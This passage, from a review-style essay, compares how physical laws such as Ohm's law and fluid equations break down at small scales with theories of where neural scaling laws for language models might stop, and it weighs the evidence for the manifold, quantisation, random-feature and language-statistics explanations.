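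The 2002 experiment disproved the claim that entropy rises in every run, but not the second law as a statement about averages. The word "violations" was therefore misleading, and the title of the 2004 paper calls the theorem "second-law-like" instead. The difference between single runs and averages matters to anyone building a molecular machine, because some of the machine's cycles will run backwards.

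The fluctuations were visible because moving the bead took very little work, comparable to the thermal energy of a single particle, which is about 4 × 10^(-21) joules at room temperature. Energy, rather than physical size, limits the everyday version of the law in this case, since the bead was 6.3 micrometres wide and contained trillions of atoms.

### Ohm's law in wires four atoms wide

Some laws hold at much smaller scales than people expected. Under Ohm's law, the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. In an ordinary wire, the resistance is proportional to the length and inversely proportional to the cross-sectional area, so the resistivity, a property of the material, doesn't depend on the wire's dimensions.

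In earlier experiments on silicon wires, resistivity rose steeply when the diameter fell below about 10 nanometres. Silicon conducts well only when it contains atoms such as phosphorus that release electrons. Near the surface of a thin wire, these atoms hold their electrons more tightly because the material outside the wire weakens their pull less than silicon does.

*Ohm's Law Survives to the Atomic Scale* (Weber, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2012) describes five wires made by burying lines of phosphorus atoms inside a silicon crystal, away from its surface. The thinnest was one atom tall and four atoms, or 1.5 nanometres, wide. At 4.2 kelvin, the current was proportional to the voltage in all five, and the resistivity didn't rise steadily as the wires got thinner.

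The reason is that the phosphorus atoms were less than 1 nanometre apart, and an electron bound to a single phosphorus atom in silicon spreads over about 2.5 nanometres. The electrons therefore overlapped and could move along the wire as in a metal. The wires were also much longer than the electrons' mean free path of about 8 nanometres, so electrons scattered many times on the way. Weber and colleagues calculated the resistance from a formula that includes this length:

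R = (12.9 kΩ/n)·(1 + L/l)

When a wire is much longer than the mean free path, the average distance an electron travels between collisions, its resistance is nearly proportional to its length. A wire only 8 nanometres long would have twice the resistance that proportionality predicts.

The evidence is less clear than the title suggests. Resistivity varied by about a factor of four between the five wires, including two of the same width, so a moderate trend with width could have gone unnoticed. In two of the wires, the measured resistance was nearly three times the calculated one. Das and Green (2012), in *Comments on "Ohm's Law Survives to the Atomic Scale"*, complain that the logarithmic graph hides such discrepancies and say the result isn't surprising, because the wires were ordinary metallic conductors. Still, the experiment shows that the earlier failure at 10 nanometres came from the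 wires' surfaces and wasn't a general limit for silicon.

### Water in channels a nanometre wide

The Navier-Stokes equations work in much narrower channels for liquids than for gases. *Nanofluidics, from bulk to interfaces* (Bocquet and Charlaix, 2009) reports that water keeps its normal viscosity in gaps as narrow as 1 to 2 nanometres, only a few molecules across. In simulations, the limit is about 1 nanometre.

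They offer a rough explanation based on time. Viscosity describes the combined effect of many molecular forces, so it makes sense only if those forces average out before the flow changes. In water, this takes about 10^(-12) seconds. A change in the flow spreads across a channel of width w in about w²/ν seconds, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density, or 10^(-6) m²/s for water. The two times are equal when:

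w = √(10^(-6) × 10^(-12)) = 10^(-9) metres

In a channel 10 nanometres wide, the flow takes 100 times as long to change as the molecular forces take to average out. At 1 nanometre, the two times are about the same. Bocquet and Charlaix call this argument tentative and say they know of no firm proof that the equations of fluid flow should work at such small scales.

Later work supports the estimate. *Fluids at the Nanoscale* (2020) gives 1 nanometre as the generally accepted limit and reports that engineers can now make channels about as narrow as one water molecule. *Continuum Nanofluidics* (2015) simulated methane molecules in a tiny channel and found that the equations described the flow well when they allowed for slip at the walls.

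Other laws can fail at larger scales in the same liquid. In channels where water's viscosity is still normal, individual molecules diffuse at a very different rate than the standard formula predicts. In simulations of carbon nanotubes so narrow that water molecules pass in single file, water flows much faster than the continuum equations predict.

### Why microscopic detail usually drops out

Averaging removes most molecular detail from large-scale behaviour. Describing each molecule in a glass of water would take an astronomical number of variables. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the water's flow with only a few, such as velocity and pressure, along with a few measured coefficients. Honey and water follow the same equations with different viscosities.

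Adding random numbers together shows how this happens. We can start with a long list of independent random numbers that average zero, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by √2 to keep their typical size the same. We then repeat this with the new list. Each round shrinks the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, by a factor of √2. After ten rounds, each number combines 1,024 of the original ones, and 1/32 of the skewness remains. As the rounds continue, almost any starting distribution approaches the same bell curve.

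Renormalisation, which Kenneth Wilson and others developed in the 1970s, applies a similar procedure to systems whose parts interact. Physicists replace each small block of atoms with one averaged unit, work out how these units affect each other, and repeat the process with larger blocks. Most details of the original forces matter less after each round, so systems that differ only in those details behave the same way at large scales. Physicists call this universality.

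Some fluids and magnets share exponents because the exponents depend on general features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature difference. The strength of a magnet with one preferred axis shrinks with the same exponent near its own critical temperature. The critical temperature and the coefficient still depend on the material.

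Universality can therefore justify applying a measured exponent to an untested material if there is good reason to think the material shares those features. A good fit to a power law isn't enough, because many power laws have nothing to do with universality. The doubt over the Hall-Petch exponent shows that a good fit may not even determine the exponent.

Small-scale details affect the overall result when there is too little to average over. In the example with random numbers, a sum of four still has half of the original skewness, and a single number has all of it. A channel one mean free path wide is similar, because a molecule collides only about once while crossing it.

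The small-scale details that a law leaves out don't all start to matter at the same point. *Rarefied gas flow in functionalized microchannels* also tested channels with an organic coating on the walls. The coating made no significant difference to the flow, even though the gas was thin enough for the usual equations to fail. The paper suggests that the effect of the walls also depends on the channel's ratio of surface area to volume.

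### Why a fit seldom shows its own limit

The fuller formulas for gas flow, electrical resistance and metal strength each include a length that the simpler laws leave out. The table shows how much each simpler law differs from the fuller formula for systems of different sizes, given as multiples of that length.

| Simple law | Missing length | Error at 1,000 times this length | Error at 100 times | Error at 10 times |
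| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas flow without slip | Mean free path of the molecules | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |
| Resistance proportional to wire length | Mean free path of the electrons | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Strength proportional to 1/√d | d0, about five boundary widths | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

(Each error is the size of the correction as a percentage of the simple law's prediction.)

Measurements accurate to 1% wouldn't reveal any of the missing lengths in systems 1,000 times larger than those lengths. Small changes in the fitted coefficients could also hide part of a larger error, as they could with a distant break in a scaling law.

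A better approach is to find the missing length independently and compare it with the size of the system, though this gives only a rough limit. When the system is 10 times the missing length, the metal formula is off by 5% and the gas formula by 60%. In silicon, Fourier's law failed at sizes more than 100 times the average mean free path.

The better physicists understand the mechanism behind a law, the earlier they can find its limit. The kinetic theory of gases gives the mean free path of air from its viscosity, pressure and temperature, so an engineer can predict when air will slip along the walls of a narrow channel without building one. Researchers had no equally settled theory of how grains strengthen metals. They had used the Hall-Petch law, which relates smaller grains to stronger metal, for more than three decades before anyone reported that the trend reverses when grains are small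 enough. They then argued about whether flawed samples explained the result.

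## Can a theory of learning say where a scaling law will stop?

No theory can yet predict where a scaling law will stop for a large language model. Several theories derive a power law from assumptions about data or networks, and each includes some quantity that determines where the law stops. But nobody has measured these quantities reliably in natural text, and very different theories can give the same exponent.

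### Dividing up the data manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A video of a spinning cup may have a million pixels per frame, but only the cup's angle changes, so the frames lie along a curve in the space of all possible images. A manifold is a curve, a surface, or their equivalent in higher dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways to move along it.

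Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function on the manifold and uses its N parameters to divide the manifold into about N regions. Each region is then about N^(-1/d) wide. Within a region, the network approximates the function with a flat surface, and the error of a flat approximation grows as the square of the width. The loss grows as the square of the error, and therefore as the fourth power of the width:

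loss above the floor ∝ N^(-4/d)

Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters.

| Intrinsic dimension (d) | Exponent (4/d) | Increase in parameters that halves the loss above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 12 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | 9,700 times |
| 90 | 0.044 | 5.9 million times |

The theory worked well on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs, and the dimension they measured was close to 4 divided by the exponent. The theory also fit their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

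The evidence from language models is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.076, which corresponds to 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension separately, from the distances between a GPT-2 model's internal representations of different texts, and got more than 90. These results are still consistent with the theory, which predicts only that the exponent should be at least 4/d. The exponent can be larger if the function splits into simpler parts. In one experiment, the target was a function of three inputs plus a function of six others, and the exponent matched the one expected for the six-input function alone.

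But a minimum of 4/90, or 0.044, is a weak prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 also satisfies it, although that exponent corresponds to only 12 dimensions. Their law includes a floor and Kaplan's doesn't, so the inferred dimension depends partly on the form of the fitted curve. The direct estimates are also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. The 4 itself depends on an assumption about smoothness. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) assumes only that the function has limited steepness, and derives an exponent of 2/d for model size.

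Under this theory, the power law ends when the model starts to overfit a finite dataset or when the loss reaches the entropy of the data. It could also bend earlier if the manifold is thin in some directions. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional until the regions are smaller than its thickness, and then the third dimension becomes visible. If text had 12 broad dimensions and 8 thin ones, the exponent would fall from 0.33 to 0.20 once models were large enough to resolve the thin ones, and the losses of smaller models would not show that this was coming.

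The theory does explain why power laws last so long. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about a million times as many when d = 20. Sharma and Kaplan therefore expect the largest model on the power law to grow exponentially with d. They checked this on artificial data, but they had to choose an arbitrary loss as the end point and extrapolate some of the curves to reach it.

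### Approaching a plateau

A steep scaling curve can be a sign that the loss is about to level off. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of power law, depending on whether model size or data is the bottleneck. In resolution-limited scaling, the bottleneck is the resource being increased, and the exponent depends on the structure of the data, as in the manifold theory. In variance-limited scaling, the bottleneck is the other resource, and the loss approaches a plateau with an exponent of 1.

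For example, suppose a developer keeps model size fixed and adds data until the model is too small to benefit much from more. Most of the remaining gap to the plateau then comes from chance differences between the training set and the full population of text. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so doubling the data halves the gap. This argument needs few assumptions about the network or the data. In experiments with very small networks or datasets, Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to the predicted value of 1 for several architectures and image datasets.

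*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds aren't separate regimes. In the linear models it studies, the bottleneck resource always has the exponent that depends on the data, while the other resource has an exponent of 1.

If a fitted curve with a floor has an exponent near 1, this therefore suggests that the other resource sets the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' additive law can't show this change in exponent, because its data exponent is 0.28 for every model size. Kaplan and colleagues' two-variable formula does approach its plateau with an exponent of 1.

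### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network learns many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. It either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the k-th quantum in this order helps predict a share of tokens proportional to k^-(a+1).

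Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the loss above the floor comes from tokens that need the rest. Adding up their shares gives:

loss above the floor ∝ (n+1)^-(a+1) + (n+2)^-(a+1) + ... ≈ n^(-a)/a

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is a. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, rarer quanta need more text, so the number learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the exponent for data is a/(a+1).

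Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents only roughly matched the theory. With a = 0.4, the exponent for training steps should have been 0.29 but was about 0.45, because networks learned the rarer subtasks faster than expected.

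They also looked for quanta in Pythia. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped the ones that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. The scaling curve implied that group size should fall as rank to the power -1.08, and the measured power was -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

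The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the scaling exponent is the amount by which the power, ignoring its minus sign, exceeds 1. A power of -1.24 implies a scaling exponent of 0.24, compared with 0.083 for the Pythia models. Halving the loss above the floor would take 18 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.24 and about 4,200 times as many with 0.083. The method also found a power of -1.1 on the artificial problem, where the true value was -1.4. Michaud and colleagues measured the 0.083 from six models, leaving out the seventh and largest because it didn't fit the curve.

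"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" acknowledges that its riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, which it calls quanta. The loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The paper suggests that these tokens depend on many quanta, but a smooth process would explain the same curves more simply.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of board positions also follow a power law when AlphaZero, a game-playing system, plays Connect Four and Pentago. This gives the assumption about frequencies some support from outside language, though a board position isn't necessarily a skill.

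In this theory, a scaling law would stop if the list of quanta ran out, and the curve might give no warning. Suppose the made-up curve L = 1.80 + 1.20·x^(-0.15) describes a network that learns quanta in proportion to x, and the list ends at x = 1,000,000. The loss would follow the curve exactly until it reached 1.95, then stop falling. A perfect fit to the earlier runs would still give a floor of 1.80, because ending the list lowers every earlier loss by the same amount compared with an endless list, which changes the fitted floor but not the shape of the curve.

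The theory could still help predict when a model will learn particular skills. If a skill helps with one token in 10 billion and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the skill should appear at about 10 trillion training tokens. But a researcher would have to estimate both numbers before any model had the skill.

### Running out of structure in the data

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) studied a network simple enough to solve mathematically. Its inner parameters keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the last layer. It is called a random-feature model because the last layer works with a fixed set of random features of the input.

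"A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws" generates its data from M hidden variables whose variances follow a power law, with the k-th variance proportional to k^-(a+1). The model learns the strongest patterns first. With N features and T training examples, it can learn roughly as many patterns as the smaller of N and T. Adding up the variances of the patterns it hasn't learned gives the same sum as in quantisation theory, so the loss falls with exponent a as the smaller of N and T grows. If only the larger one grows, the loss levels off. It is best to increase both in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

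The power law holds only while M is much larger than both N and T. Once either exceeds M, the data have no more structure of the same kind to learn, and the model's behaviour changes. Maloney and colleagues checked their solution in this range against simulations, but say that nobody has seen this change in a large language model.

This is the clearest prediction of a stopping point in any of these theories, but forecasters can't use it without knowing M for natural text. Maloney and colleagues control M because they generate the data, and they leave its value for real text and images as an open question. Their model also leaves out feature learning and limits on training compute, both of which matter in real networks.

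### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for data from two properties of text. Their argument has three steps:

1. Words that are close together tell us more about each other than words that are far apart. The strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(-β).
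2. A finite text also contains chance correlations, whose size falls as D^(-1/2) for D training tokens. A model can learn a real correlation only if it exceeds this noise, so the farthest useful token is at a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^(-γ). Putting in the distance from the second step gives a loss above the floor proportional to D^(-γ/(2β)).

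They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, for example, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 20%. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on increasing amounts of each text, the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the uncertainty over most of the range.

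But the prediction comes only partly from the text. They found β by counting pairs of tokens, but there are far too many possible contexts to find γ by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also doesn't predict the floor.

The theory predicts where the curve should bend. One bend comes when the useful context reaches the longest context the model can read. Another could come from the text itself, because correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance power law, since their datasets were too small for longer distances to matter. With more data, the scaling exponent should change. For instance, if β fell to 0.5 and γ stayed the same, it would rise from 0.141 to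 0.265.

The experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can read 100,000 or more. With the WikiText value of β, extending the useful context from 32 tokens to 100,000 would take nearly 4 million times as much text. The formula may therefore not describe today's largest models.

### Collapsing many curves onto one

Predicting whole curves is a harder test for a theory than predicting one exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss separately for predictions made with different amounts of context, and the resulting curves were quite different. They then multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided the amount of data by n^(2β), where n is the number of tokens of context. The rescaled curves fell roughly onto a single curve, as the theory predicts.

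Values of β outside the measured range usually made the collapse visibly worse. One exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, for which values between 0.6 and 0.7 worked better than the measured 0.88. The researchers have no explanation for this yet.

*Scaling with Collapse* found that loss curves for different model sizes can also collapse onto a single curve. This shows that the runs learn in a similar way at different sizes, but it doesn't identify the mechanism or show that the next size will fall on the same curve.

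### Whether the data set the exponent

Some researchers argue that scaling laws come mainly from the data. Natural data contain a few strong patterns and many weaker ones, and the strengths follow a power law. Any sufficiently flexible network learns the strong patterns first, so all such networks should follow power laws too. The architecture would mostly affect how much a given amount of training achieves.

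Good evidence supports part of this. Sharma and Kaplan note that transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, had similar exponents over a wide range of sizes. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to images strongly changed the exponent, but merging the categories a network had to recognise hardly affected it.

But the exponent depends on the network as well as the data. Bahri and colleagues found that networks that learn their own features scale noticeably better than those with random features, and that widening a network raises the exponent up to a point. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents than deep ones on the same text, because they can't quickly learn to combine many words of context. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, need less data than transformers.

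Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that deep architectures may form a universality class, meaning that they share scaling exponents, as some fluids and magnets do. If so, the data would determine the exponent, and switching between architectures in the class would not change it. An architecture outside the class might have a better exponent. The evidence so far comes from only a few architectures at small scale.

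### One exponent, several mechanisms

The loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. Cagnetta and colleagues cite *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, which found power laws in models trained on random walks through graphs, with no explicit power law in the data. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025) on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Superposition can produce a power law in the loss even when the features don't follow one.

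Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If interference between features causes most of the removable loss, that loss should fall roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the removable loss should fall roughly as the number of parameters raised to the power −1/3.

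This is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 for model size, but other theories can match it just as easily.

| Mechanism | What would give an exponent of 1/3 for model size | What would end the power law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing up a manifold | 12 dimensions | Reaching the entropy of the data, or resolving thin dimensions |
| Learning quanta | Frequencies that fall as rank to the power -4/3 | Running out of quanta |
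| Random features | Variances that fall as rank to the power -4/3 | More features or examples than hidden variables |
| Overlapping features | Depth that grows in proportion to width | Enough width for every feature to have its own direction |

A good fit therefore can't show which mechanism is at work, and the mechanisms imply different stopping points. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, had already counted at least three distinct explanations for resolution-limited scaling. More than one could be right. For example, overlap might limit narrow networks while rare skills limit wide ones.

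Researchers could narrow the options by measuring the exponents for model size and data in the same set of runs. Bahri and colleagues' version of the manifold theory predicts that the two are equal, while quantisation theory predicts that an exponent of 0.34 for model size comes with one of 0.25 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which is slightly closer to quantisation theory. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, which fits neither theory. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and concluded that the results were too messy to decide between the theories. A useful test would need well-tuned runs and a much better estimate of the floor.

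Other experiments could each test one mechanism. To test for quanta, researchers could train each model size with many random seeds and check whether the loss on a single token still drops suddenly after averaging. To test for overlap, they could compare wide, shallow networks with narrow, deep ones that have the same number of parameters. Shuffling the sentences in a training set would weaken long-range correlations but leave each sentence intact. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula should predict the new exponent from the new values of β and γ.

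### Has any theory made a successful prediction in advance?

For small models, Cagnetta and colleagues come closest. They say their theory predicted the exponent for two datasets, and that no earlier theory could do this for any modern language model trained on natural text. For large language models, none of these papers reports a correct prediction of an exponent before someone had measured it. Sharma and Kaplan already knew the exponent was 0.076, and Michaud and colleagues used the measured exponent to predict the sizes of their groups of tokens.

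None of them reports a correct prediction of a break in a large language model's scaling either. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is still unclear how such theories apply to these models, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as an open problem.

The change in WikiText's correlations at about 32 tokens allows a fairly easy test. Researchers could measure the correlations in a larger collection of similar articles, calculate how much text a model needs before longer distances matter, and publish where they expect the scaling law to bend before training past that point.
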